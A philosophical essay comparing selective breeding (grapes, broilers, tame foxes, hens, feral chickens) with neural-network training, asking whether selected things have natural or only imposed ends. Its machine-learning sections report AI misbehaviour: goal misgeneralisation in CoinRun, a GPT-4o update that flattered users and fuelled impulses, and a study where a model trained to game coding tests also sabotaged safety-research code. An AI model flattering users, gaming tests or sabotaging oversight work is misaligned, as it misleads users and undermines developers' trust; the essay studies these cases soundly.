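A wild grapevine puts sugar into its fruit, and birds eat the fruit and carry the seeds elsewhere. Without seeds, the sugar appears to be wasted, though people clearly benefit from seedless fruit. Ricardo-Rodrigues, Laranjo and colleagues (2022), in *What are seedless table grapes?*, attribute the recent growth in the cultivation and consumption of table grapes mainly to seedless varieties.

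In *Seedless Grapes*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2007) argues that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at the same time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* explains, he thinks the fruit of a seedless vine still helps the vine spread, because people like the grapes and plant more vines from cuttings. The fruit therefore performs its biological function by performing its cultural one, and vice versa.

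Aristotle counts reproduction among the most natural activities of living things, even though a wild vine gains nothing from its seedlings. A vine in California likewise gains nothing when somebody plants a cutting from it in Chile, but that doesn't show that being copied serves only the grower's ends. The cutting still grows its own roots after the grower cuts and plants it.

Sperber's functions differ from a hylomorphist's natural ends because they depend on what makes a kind of plant spread, not on its form. He also concludes that the line between natural things and artefacts is too blurred for "artifact" to be a useful theoretical term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, more cautiously, that a blurred line may still be worth drawing for some purposes, but that we can't assume it marks a deep division in nature. Even this weaker claim casts doubt on Callicott's early argument,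 which moves straight from calling a chicken an artefact to denying that it has natural behaviour.

How grapes become seedless complicates the example. According to Macquarie University's *White grapes and seedless grapes*, pollination and fertilisation happen as usual, but the embryos then abort, leaving tiny specks in the fruit. To cross two seedless varieties, breeders remove the embryos before they abort and grow them in tissue culture.

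So breeders kept vines in which seed development stops early, rather than giving the vine a new activity. The embryos can keep growing if someone removes them in time, so a hylomorphist could say that the vine has a natural end of producing seeds, that it regularly fails to reach that end, and that people happen to like the result. Someone else could say that stopping early is normal for this variety, because the gene responsible is the vine's own. They disagree about whether to judge the vine by the standard of its species or its variety, and the breeder's wishes don't settle that.

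In either case, producing seedless fruit is a small part of what the vine does. The vine still takes up water, climbs towards the light and repairs its wounds. Growers rely on all of this, because they can get seedless grapes only from a plant that keeps itself alive.

### The broiler chicken

Broilers are chickens bred for meat. In *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, Zuidhof, Schneider and colleagues (2014) compared a commercial broiler with two older strains that researchers had kept without further selection. All the birds ate the same feed.

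| Strain | Average weight at 56 days | Weight divided by days |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 16 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 32 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 75 g |

The modern bird was more than four times as heavy as the 1957 bird at the same age. The difference can't be due to feed, so most of it presumably comes from breeding. Producers get more meat in less time.

Broiler chickens often develop leg problems. Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed how 51,000 birds walked in British commercial flocks. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 per cent walked poorly, including 3.3 per cent that could hardly walk. The main risk factors were linked to fast growth.

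A broiler chicken can reach its target weight on time and still walk badly. Such a bird may serve the producer's purpose, but there is also something wrong with it as a chicken. That would be hard to explain if broilers had only their breeders' ends.

Lame broilers behave as though something is wrong. Danbury, Weeks and colleagues (2000) offered broilers two feeds, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamer the bird, the larger the share of its food that was drugged. Nobody bred broilers to treat their own pain. Defenders of the transmission principle could say that people are projecting their sympathy onto the birds, but this behavior makes that less convincing, and it isn't the only evidence that the birds have ends.

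Lee describes a similar case in pigs. In 1985, researchers inserted the human growth hormone gene into pig embryos. Nineteen pigs with the gene developed problems including deformed bodies, ulcers, arthritis and weak immune systems, and all were sterile. Lee says that the pigs suffered. So even an organism that she considers a clear case of a biotic artefact can do badly by a standard unrelated to what its makers wanted.

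### Separating the trait from the organism

A hylomorphist could compromise by holding that the breeder's purpose gives the selected trait an imposed end, while the organism as a whole has a nature and natural ends of its own. For example, pleasing fanciers would be the end of the tumbler pigeon's short beak but not of the pigeon itself. This keeps part of the transmission principle without treating the bird as an artifact.

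The compromise works well for the beak, because the beak's shortness does nothing for the pigeon. Other traits are less tidy.

| Bred trait | What people get from it | What the organism gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Short beak in a pigeon | A look they like | Difficulty hatching |
| Fast growth in a broiler | More meat, sooner | A bigger body, often with bad legs |
| Seedlessness in a grapevine | Fruit that is easier to eat | More copies, through cuttings |
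| Mildew resistance in a grapevine | Less spraying | Better health |
| Herding in a sheepdog | Control of the sheep | An activity that it seeks out |

Suppose two vines have the same gene for resisting mildew. One got it from a mutation in the wild, and the other from a breeder who wanted to save money on spraying. The gene protects both vines in the same way. If protecting the wild vine is a natural end, it would be strange to say that protecting the bred vine serves only the breeder. The bred vine's resistance seems to serve both the vine's own end and the breeder's, since it saves the breeder money by keeping the vine healthy.

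Fast growth doesn't fit the compromise neatly either, because growing is one of a chicken's natural ends and breeders only changed its speed. We can say the speed has an imposed end, but it doesn't follow that the growing does.

Herding is an even harder case, because many young border collies try to round up ducks or children before anyone has trained them. Shepherds bred this drive into the dogs for their own purposes, but it now belongs to the dogs, and a collie with nothing to herd can become miserable. Rollin would presumably say that breeding has changed the dog's telos. A Thomist could answer that herding is a modified form of hunting, which was already part of a dog's nature. On both accounts, the end of herding isn't merely imposed, even though people selected for the trait.

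The compromise therefore needs correcting. A breeder's selection can give a trait an imposed end, but whether the trait also has a natural end depends on what it contributes to the organism's life, or on whether the organism itself now tends towards what the breeder wanted.

Even the corrected version requires the trait to belong to an organism with a nature. Lee imagines that genetic engineers might one day produce a bird with no wings, feathers, beak or feelings, whose avocado-coloured flesh tastes of strawberries. Almost everything noticeable about it would be there because somebody wanted it, but she points out that it would still rely on the original bird's mechanisms to digest and breathe. So under the compromise, even this bird could have natural ends.

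On the compromise, something with no nature beneath its selected traits would, unlike a domesticated organism, have only imposed ends as a whole, because there is no underlying organism to have others. Tarzan's hammock is an example. If we remove everything he contributed to it, we are left with lianas, not a simpler hammock.

However, the compromise leaves open whether a nature has to exist before selection starts. Dogs and vines always have one beforehand, while laboratory water does not. If a trained network has only silicon and metal beneath its trained functions, it can't get natural ends as a bred dog does, by keeping those of an earlier organism. Training would have to produce a new nature, and the dog is not an example of that.

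## Whether selection produces what the selector aimed at

The result of selection often doesn't do what the chooser wanted. A breeder who wants productive hens may get hens that kill each other, and a company that wants a helpful chatbot may get one that flatters people. This shouldn't happen if the transmission principle is right and a chooser's purpose passes down intact.

The designer's aim is what the breeder or engineer wants. The selection criterion is the rule for deciding what to keep, such as a tameness score or a loss function. The product is the resulting animal or network. The product may not serve the aim, because the criterion may measure the aim poorly or the product may score well for reasons the designer didn't foresee.

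### Tame foxes

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia. Dugatkin (2018) explains in *The silver fox domestication experiment* that Belyaev wondered why so many domesticated species have floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, even though people wanted horses for transport and cattle for food. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that early breeders had always chosen the calmest animals, and that the other traits were genetically linked to tameness.

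*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut 1999) describes Belyaev's fox-breeding experiment, which Trut helped to run from the start. Belyaev began with 30 males and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters offered each month-old pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. They then scored the fox for tameness, and only that score decided whether it could breed. In later years they typically let no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. They didn't train the foxes because they wanted any lasting change to come from breeding.

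At first, the top class was for foxes that wagged their tails and whined in a friendly way. By the sixth generation, some pups were licking the experimenters and whimpering for attention, and the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite". Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* puts the elite at 2 per cent of that generation. According to Trut, the elite made up 18 per cent of pups by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent of the population when she wrote.

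Selecting foxes for tameness produced tame foxes, but other physical changes also appeared, although nobody was selecting for looks. White patches came first, in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs or misaligned jaws. Most of these traits stayed rare, with rates ranging from a few foxes per hundred to a few per 10,000.

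Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute the usual story that selection for tameness caused these changes. Trut says the founders were already tamer than wild foxes, although Dugatkin writes that the experiment started from "what amounted to a population of wild foxes". Lord and colleagues trace the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. They deliberately selected for white markings, and some of their foxes had floppy ears. So several of the supposedly new traits were decades old when Belyaev began.

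Lord and colleagues set three conditions for linking a trait to selection for tameness. The trait has to appear or spread when the selection starts, it has to be more common in selected foxes than in unselected ones, and the tamer individuals among the selected foxes have to be more likely to have it. For the last condition, they found no data on any of the traits. For the second, they collected these figures:

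| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The first two differences look large, but both populations descend from few founders, so chance could have produced them. The curled tails may just be part of how friendly foxes greet people, since foxes raise their tails when they are excited.

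Later research hasn't settled the dispute. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that Trut rejects the claim that the traits already existed, though she accepts that a small share of fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply by other biologists, calls the three conditions too restrictive. The critics Lord, Larson and Karlsson answer in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the data still don't show that the syndrome exists. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found larger skull differences between wild and farmed foxes than between tame and unselected farmed foxes. This supports the critics, but the samples were small.

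The University of Illinois' *Genetic patterns of world's farmed, domesticated foxes revealed via historical deep-dive* describes a genetic study that found the Siberian foxes have the same North American origins as other farmed foxes. However, *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* reports that breeding the wild ancestors of chickens for tameness also changed how they play. An advantage of that experiment is that researchers can compare the birds with domestic chickens.

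The foxes are therefore good evidence that breeders can get a behaviour they select for, but weak evidence that floppy ears come with tameness. That link matters less for the question about ends than it does in biology. Nobody chose the ears, whether they are a side effect of genes linked to tameness or spread by chance, but that doesn't make having floppy ears an end of the fox's own.

The foxes' friendliness is more relevant because selection succeeded in producing it. Belyaev wanted to find out how domestication works, but the foxes that whimper for attention want attention and don't share his interest. If he had used the same test to breed pets for sale, the foxes would have turned out the same. So even when a selection criterion works perfectly, an animal need not acquire its breeder's end.

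### Choosing hens by the cage

Hens that share a cage can peck each other to death. A breeder who wants more eggs might choose the best layers, but a hen's own egg count leaves out what she does to the others. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* distinguishes a gene's direct effect, on the animal that carries it, from its associative effect, on that animal's companions. In a cage of n birds, one hen's effect on the whole cage is

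total effect = direct effect + (n − 1) × effect on each companion

Suppose a hen in a cage of nine lays 20 more eggs a year than average, but her pecking makes each of the other eight lay 5 fewer. She changes the cage's yearly total by 20 − 8 × 5 = −20 eggs. A breeder who selects hens by their individual egg counts will choose her. If nine of her daughters inherit all of this and share a cage, each gains 20 eggs from her own genes and loses 40 to her sisters' pecking, so egg production falls even though the breeder selected for more eggs. The simple breeder's equation can't predict this fall, because a heritability between 0 and 1 can shrink the parents' advantage but can't reverse it.

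The American geneticist William Muir and his colleagues instead kept or rejected whole families according to how the group performed. They housed hens with the same father together in cages of nine. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone, where no other hens could peck them.

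This comparison doesn't show what would have happened if Muir had selected single birds. An experiment with Japanese quail addresses that question for weight rather than eggs. The researchers fed the quail only once a day and limited their access to the feeder, so one bird could gain weight at another's expense. They bred one line for direct effects alone and another for total effects. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports that after 23 rounds of selection, the total-effects line had gained about 0.5 grams per hatch, while the direct-effects line had gained no weight and its mortality had risen.

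The result of selection also depends on who the birds live with. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* compared quail that lived with relatives and quail that lived in random groups. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the groups of relatives, but by only 0.13 grams in the random groups, too little to distinguish from no change. A bird that pushes others away from the feeder probably has siblings that do the same. If it lives with them, its own weight reflects the harm that its genes do as well as the benefit.

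In these experiments the breeders' aim stayed the same while the criterion or the housing changed, and the resulting animals differed greatly. The bully hen shows one way an animal can fail to meet its breeder's aim, since she gets food and space at the expense of the other hens and the farmer. If hens have ends of their own, as hylomorphists think, the breeder's aim fails here because she pursues her own ends too effectively.

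### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of a similar gap in machine learning comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The network received a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers later put the coin somewhere else, the character often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over the obstacles on the way.

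The designers wanted the character to get the coin, and the reward measured that. But in every original training level, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't favour either. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the character less often headed for the right-hand end instead of the coin.

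They found the same pattern in a game where the character needs keys to open chests. Only opening chests earned a reward, but keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the character kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Fourie notes that it differs from other failures outside the training conditions because the system stays competent and doesn't act at random.

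The CoinRun result is a problem for selected-effects theories as well as for the transmission principle. Training kept the tendency to run right because it led to the coin, so we could say that the tendency's function is to get the coin and that it fails when the coin is moved. We could also say that its function is to reach the end of the level and that it still succeeds. The training history fits both descriptions. A similar puzzle arises about whether a toad's perceptual states represent flies or just small, dark, moving things.

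### Flattery and cheating on tests

The reward in CoinRun measured the right thing, but a good measure is harder to find for commercial chatbots. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

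According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and notes that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 in users' ratings.

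| | Main signal | Users' ratings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Training would favour honesty on the main signal alone, but it favours flattery once the ratings are added. The ratings still contain useful information, since a thumbs down often means something went wrong. OpenAI's account fits fairly well with what Fourie calls misweighting, in which a reward includes the right properties but gives them the wrong relative importance.

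OpenAI's checks before the release didn't prevent the mistake. Its automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Defenders of the transmission principle could say that the flattery came from the users' purposes, because users rewarded it. But a user who clicks on a pleasant answer is judging only that answer. Users didn't choose to train a model that would encourage strangers to act on impulse, and OpenAI didn't want one. The behaviour came from combining millions of small approvals with OpenAI's training procedure, and it is hard to find anyone whose purpose it was.

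Training can also spread a behaviour well beyond the tasks where it earned a reward. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), researchers mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a test program quit early and report success instead of writing working code.

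The researchers gave a model documents that described such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse in tests unrelated to getting a good score. For example, it cooperated with people who had harmful plans. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

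In another version of the experiment, the researchers added a line to the model's instructions during training saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They think the model had already learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other misconduct, and that the instruction broke this association.

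This resembles Belyaev's idea that breeding for one trait can produce others because they share causes. The evidence for the network is better in one respect, because MacDiarmid and colleagues could repeat the training with one thing changed, while the fox breeders couldn't repeat the breeding they began in 1959 with the same animals. But the researchers who trained the network deliberately set up the conditions for cheating, so their experiment shows that the effect is possible but doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary training.

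The two versions of the experiment rewarded the same thing and produced almost the same rate of cheating, but the resulting models behaved very differently in other situations. Knowing what was rewarded, and even that the model learned to get the reward, was not enough to predict what else it would tend to do.

### When the criterion states the aim correctly

Trying to prevent these failures by building the engineers' aim into the criterion more carefully can backfire. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) considers a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case could kill the patient, while a false alarm is an inconvenience. If doctors think a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems sensible to use a loss function that penalises it 99 times as heavily.

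Autor and colleagues compared two methods. One trained the network with the weighted loss. The other trained it with an ordinary loss, which ignores the doctors' priorities, and adjusted its predictions afterwards by a formula. If q is the ordinary prediction that a patient has pneumonia, and there are only two possible answers, the formula is

adjusted prediction = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

Both methods were run five times and scored by the weighted loss, which was the first method's training objective. The second method still did better. For pneumonia, its average loss was 0.749, against 0.805 for the first. It did better in every run and at every stage of training.

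The researchers got the same result for three other X-ray findings and with a different kind of network that sorted everyday photographs. The improvement ranged from 1.4 per cent for one of the X-ray findings to 27 per cent for pictures of cats. When they scored the final yes-or-no decisions instead of the probabilities, the differences were smaller, and in two cases there was no average difference.

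Their explanation is that a loss function affects what a network learns as well as which answer it gives. The formula shows why the weighting can weaken learning:

| Actual probability of pneumonia | Best prediction under the weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

The weighted loss barely penalises a network for failing to tell a patient with a 10 per cent risk from one with a 90 per cent risk, because the network should give a high prediction for both. So training does little to strengthen the parts of the network that would distinguish them, though these parts matter a great deal under the ordinary loss. But the weighted loss rewards finer distinctions among very low risks, so Autor and colleagues allow that it could work better where the early stages of learning are easy. They also note that weighted losses have improved results on other benchmarks.

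The method matters because training does not always find the best possible network. It finds a network by following the slopes of its loss, and a different loss has different slopes. In the X-ray experiments, the engineers served the doctors' aim better by leaving it out of training and adding it at the end.

This is a problem for the argument that the engineers' choice of loss determines the functions of trained parts. Suppose part of the second network detects a cloudy patch in a lung. Training strengthened this part under a loss that weighted missed cases and false alarms equally. The doctors' priorities entered later, through one line of arithmetic, so they can't explain why the part is there. Yet the part serves the doctors' aim better than parts that training selected under a loss that included that aim.

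### Arrows that miss

Thomists have a good reply to all these examples. If an archer aims at a target and hits a tree, the arrow hasn't acquired an end of its own. Its only end was to hit the target, and it failed. Likewise, an inventor's can opener is for opening cans even if it doesn't work, and a chatbot that flatters people may simply be failing to be helpful.

Aristotle gives this reply some support in the second book of the *Physics*. He observes that mistakes happen in the crafts, as when someone who knows how to write makes a slip or a doctor gives the wrong dose. He says similar mistakes happen in nature, and he explains monstrous births as failures to reach an end. So a bad result in craft or nature doesn't show that there was no end.

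The reply refutes the argument that a network must have ends of its own because it doesn't do what its engineers wanted. But Aristotle finds errors in both craft and nature, so his comparison doesn't show that a network's ends are imposed either. A misspelt word, an error in craft, fails by the writer's standard, while a deformed calf, an error in nature, fails by the standard of its own kind, whatever the farmer thinks. A flattering chatbot fails by OpenAI's standard, which leaves open whether it also has a standard of its own.

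The arrow is also a poor comparison for CoinRun. An arrow that misses sticks in the tree, whereas the character in CoinRun gets past one obstacle after another in new levels and reliably arrives somewhere its designers didn't want it to go. Fourie says an artefact can malfunction relative to its makers' intention while still working according to its actual structure. That describes the CoinRun network well, but it means the makers' intention no longer explains what the network does.

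A defender of the transmission principle might respond that the selector passes down the criterion, not the aim. The flattering chatbot's end is then to score well, and it succeeds. But the CoinRun network doesn't follow its criterion either, because the reward was for getting the coin, wherever the coin was. The defender could then say that the network's end is whatever scored well in the training levels. This covers running to the right, but nobody had that as a purpose, so the principle has become a selected-effects theory with no purpose to pass down.

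The defender can do better by treating running right as a means. In the training levels it was a way to get the coin, so it served an imposed end, and it becomes a bad means when the coin moves. This is consistent, and it keeps the coin as the only end. But the imposed end now exists only in what the designers want, as the hammock's end does in what Tarzan wants, so predicting what the network will do in a new level requires examining the network.

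A tendency can be reliable and unintended without being a natural end. Suppose a factory wires a thermostat wrongly, so that it holds a room at 25 degrees when its makers wanted 20. If someone opens a window, it turns up the heating until the room is back at 25. Nobody wants that temperature, but a hylomorphist would still say that the thermostat is an arrangement of metal and plastic and has no natural end of keeping rooms at 25 degrees. Feser's heap of vines that holds back water is a similar case.

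An unintended tendency might be a natural end, a failed means to an imposed end, or just an effect of how something's parts happen to fit together. A match between aim and product also doesn't settle whether an end is natural or imposed. The elite foxes turned out as their breeders wanted, but their longing for company is still their own.

### Telling an unintended end from a malfunction

Some of these possibilities imply different behaviour, so experiments can help distinguish them. A plain malfunction usually disrupts behaviour. If the CoinRun character had jumped into walls or stood still whenever the coin was moved, there would be no reason to think it had a different goal. Instead, it kept heading skilfully to the same place, which strengthens the case for an unintended goal.

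Even so, the network might only have a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. An experimenter could test this by building levels where the route to the far wall goes back to the left for a while. If the character turns round and reaches the wall, its behaviour depends on where the wall is. If it keeps running into a dead end on the right, it has only a habit that took it to the wall in earlier levels, and "goal" is too strong a word for that.

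The same approach would work for flattery. A tester could tell the chatbot that a user hates praise. If the model merely had a habit of praising people, it would continue, but if its behaviour tracked approval, it would switch to something the user liked better, such as blunt criticism of the user's rivals. OpenAI's description of what went wrong slightly favours the second possibility, because praising people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger are different behaviours that can all please people. But OpenAI was not reporting a controlled test.

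Engineers can also repeat training with one thing changed, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in some training levels. This shows what the tendency depended on when it formed. Breeders rarely have this option, so Lord and colleagues ask whether the tamer foxes are also the ones with white patches. If they aren't, the patches probably have nothing to do with tameness. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* made a similar check and found that a dog's pigmentation doesn't predict its level of the stress hormone cortisol.

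The badly wired thermostat would pass most of these tests. It brings the room to 25 degrees from above or below, and it responds to the temperature rather than following a fixed routine. The tests can therefore distinguish an unintended goal from a breakdown or a habit, but they can't show that the goal is a natural end.

Further evidence could come from a sign that something can go wrong for the network itself, even when it scores well and satisfies its engineers and users. Lame broilers gave such a sign by eating more of the feed that contained a painkiller. The experiments on CoinRun, flattery and cheating tested for failures by people's standards, so they could not detect such a sign. Its absence wouldn't prove that a network has no natural ends, since phosphorus has a natural end without having any good of its own. A hylomorphist would still have to ask whether the network has a substantial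 form, and how often it does what its engineers wanted doesn't help answer that.

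## Whether the comparison with breeding carries over to machines

Hylomorphists treat the bred dog as a counterexample to the strong version of the transmission principle. A defender of the principle can accept what they say about dogs and reply that a trained network is too unlike a dog for the example to matter. Networks differ from dogs in many ways, but a given difference might either save the principle or provide a separate argument against natural ends in machines that works just as well without the principle.

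### Starting with something alive

The most obvious difference between breeding and training is that breeders start with living things. Wolves hunted, ate and raised pups before anyone bred them, and breeders only altered what was already there. Training usually starts with random numbers, so an untrained network seems to contain nothing that could compete with the engineers' purpose.

To use this difference, a defender has to amend the principle to say that a chooser's purpose gives a thing only imposed ends unless the thing came from something that already had a nature. This exception is too broad, because silicon has a nature too. So the defender has to require that the earlier thing had a nature of the same kind, as a dog's parents do. But laboratory water is a counterexample to that version, since it comes from hydrogen and oxygen rather than other water.

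The defender could restrict the rule to living things, but Aristotle would have rejected that version. Babcock and McShea (2021) explain in *An externalist teleology* that he believed in spontaneous generation. He thought that shellfish form without parents when earth, water and air combine in the right way and "vital heat" acts on them. No such process exists, and scholars disagree about how well it fits his theory of natural ends. Still, he counted the shellfish as animals. If a fisherman had stirred the mud to get more oysters, it is hard to believe that Aristotle would have said the oysters had only the fisherman's ends.

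A dog's nature has an obvious source in its parents, but a network's would not. Anyone who credits a network with a nature therefore has more to explain, because of what the network is made from and not because of who chose its loss function.

### Fine-tuning as the closest parallel to breeding

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already predicts text, rather than from random numbers. A company that wants an assistant for lawyers starts with a network that has already learned English, just as a breeder who wants a guard dog starts with existing dogs.

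The toy network with two parameters shows how much the starting point matters. Its inputs were 1 and 2, the correct answer was 10, and training could bring the parameters either to 4 and 3 or to 2 and 4. Suppose engineers now fine-tune both versions, using the same loss and learning rate as before, on inputs 2 and 1 with a correct answer of 12.

| Parameters before | First answer to the new question | Parameters after | Answer to the old question afterwards |
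|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 11 | 4.4 and 3.2 | 10.8 |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 3.6 and 4.8 | 13.2 |

Both versions end up answering 12 to the new question. The criterion was the same and the two versions had behaved identically on the old question, but they come out different. Breeders see this regularly, since selecting for tameness produces tame foxes when applied to foxes and tame junglefowl when applied to junglefowl. MacDiarmid and colleagues likewise suspected that their model's wider misbehaviour came from what it had already associated with cheating.

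So a defender can't say that engineers always start with a system that has no tendencies. If the transmission principle doesn't apply to a dog because it had tendencies before anyone selected it, the principle shouldn't apply to a fine-tuned model either.

A hylomorphist has a good answer to this: having dispositions is not the same as having a nature. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, and nearly everything has some. A hammock tends to swing when someone climbs into it, so it would have a nature if dispositions were enough for one. Even a network with random parameters has dispositions, because it gives a definite (though useless) output for every input.

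For Aristotle, the tendency also has to belong to the thing because of what it is. Feser's example is the metal in a watch. It conducts electricity and bends because it is metal, but it turns the hands only because somebody cut it into gears. Both kinds of tendency are real, but only the first comes from the metal's nature. With a pretrained model, we would have to know whether predicting English is more like conducting electricity or turning the hands. We can't settle this by studying fine-tuning, because the same doubt applies to the model before fine-tuning.

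Older tendencies also hold up less well in networks than in bred animals, because a network can lose the ability it was first trained for and still run. After fine-tuning, the second version of the toy network answers 13.2 to a question it used to get right, and nothing in it tends to restore the old answer. Breeders can ruin a chicken's legs, but they can't produce a line of chickens unable to digest food, because the birds would die before they could breed.

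I don't put much weight on this, though, because engineers can protect an old ability by mixing old examples into the new training, and animals can lose important abilities too.

### When the people leave

Tarzan has to keep re-tying his hammock, but a dog goes on living as a dog without anyone re-breeding it. Breeds are less secure, because greyhounds would soon disappear if their owners stopped controlling which dogs mated, though there would still be plenty of dogs.

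Feral populations, which descend from escaped domestic animals or plants, show what happens when breeders stop choosing. *Population structure and hybridisation in a population of Hawaiian feral chickens* (Martin Cerezo, López and colleagues, 2023) lists feral dogs, horses, pigs, goats, pigeons, salmon, honeybees, rice and radishes, among others. *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories* (Nieto-Blázquez, Gómez-Suárez and colleagues, 2024) reports genetic links between domestic cats in North America and feral cats on both islands it covers, one in Australia and one in Hawaii.

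The chickens of Kauai, another Hawaiian island, are a well-studied case. Storms in 1982 and 1992 wrecked the island's coops, and almost all the domestic chickens escaped. Kauai had few feral birds before the storms, but their numbers rose sharply afterwards. The feral birds now live with predators, parasites and competition for mates, and no breeder decides which of them reproduce.

Kauai's feral chickens had wild relatives on the island, so they aren't a pure test of what bred chickens can do alone. Polynesian settlers brought red junglefowl to Kauai in about 1200, and people released another 857 in 1939. Martin Cerezo and colleagues estimate from the DNA of 23 feral birds that the feral population mixed with junglefowl in about 1981 (range 1976 to 1995), which fits the dates of the storms. The escaped birds may therefore have got some useful genes from the junglefowl.

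In *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken*, Johnsson, Gering and colleagues (2016) looked for the effects of feral life on chickens' genes by searching for stretches of DNA that vary unusually little from bird to bird. Such stretches can be a sign that selection has spread one version through the population. With one method they found 37 stretches, 26 of which didn't overlap with those found by the same method in domestic chickens. About 25 of the 37 seem to come from domestic birds and only 6 from junglefowl. They warn that without DNA from before the selection began, it is almost impossible to be sure that selection caused the pattern.

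If they are right, going feral doesn't simply undo domestication. Two gene variants that are standard in modern domestic breeds still circulate on Kauai alongside the older versions. Brooding is probably under stronger selection. Breeders reduced it to get more eggs, but in the wild an egg won't hatch unless a hen sits on it. One gene in the 37 stretches is linked to brooding in laboratory crosses of junglefowl and domestic hens.

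An abandoned hammock goes back to being lianas, while an abandoned flock remains chickens, though of a slightly different sort. By Feser's test, the breed seems somewhat like the hammock and the chicken like the vine, which fits the compromise that separates a selected trait from the organism that has it. If chickens had only their breeders' ends, the Kauai birds would be very hard to explain, since their breeders have been gone for decades.

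People have bred domestic silkworms for silk for about 5,000 years, and the insects now depend completely on humans to survive and reproduce, according to *KAIKObase*, a paper on a silkworm genome database. *A Review of the Implications of Heterozygosity and Inbreeding on Germplasm Biodiversity* also reports that they can't survive in the wild. Adult moths of both sexes can't fly, according to *Flight Muscle and Wing Mechanical Properties are Involved in Flightlessness*.

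Yet a silkworm eats its leaves, sheds its skin, spins a cocoon and turns into a moth inside it. The farmer brings the leaves but doesn't assemble the moth, whereas Tarzan has to restore the hammock's own arrangement. So a fairer test, which the silkworm passes and the hammock fails, is whether a thing keeps up its own arrangement in suitable surroundings, whoever provides them.

A trained network also seems to pass this test. After training, engineers can delete the loss function and all the training data, and the network will predict text exactly as before. Functions that exist only because of the engineers' choice of loss can therefore outlast the loss. But a watch also keeps telling the time after the watchmaker dies, and hylomorphists don't conclude from this that the watch has a nature.

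In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), the biologist Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock use watches to draw a finer distinction. An old mechanical watch that has fallen behind stays behind until somebody resets it, whereas a modern watch that takes the time from a phone corrects itself. McShea and Babcock think this kind of recovery is typical of goal-directed things. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food keeps returning to its course after being knocked off it.

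The parameters of a finished network are like the old watch. Suppose the toy network has settled on 4 and 3, and a fault changes the 4 to a 5, so that its answer rises from 10 to 11. If training is still running, it will move the parameters to 4.8 and 2.6, which brings the answer back to 10, but if training has ended, the answer stays at 11. The parameters recover only while the loss is in use, and the procedure that corrects them is outside the network. So the fact that a network outlasts its loss is poor evidence that it has a nature.

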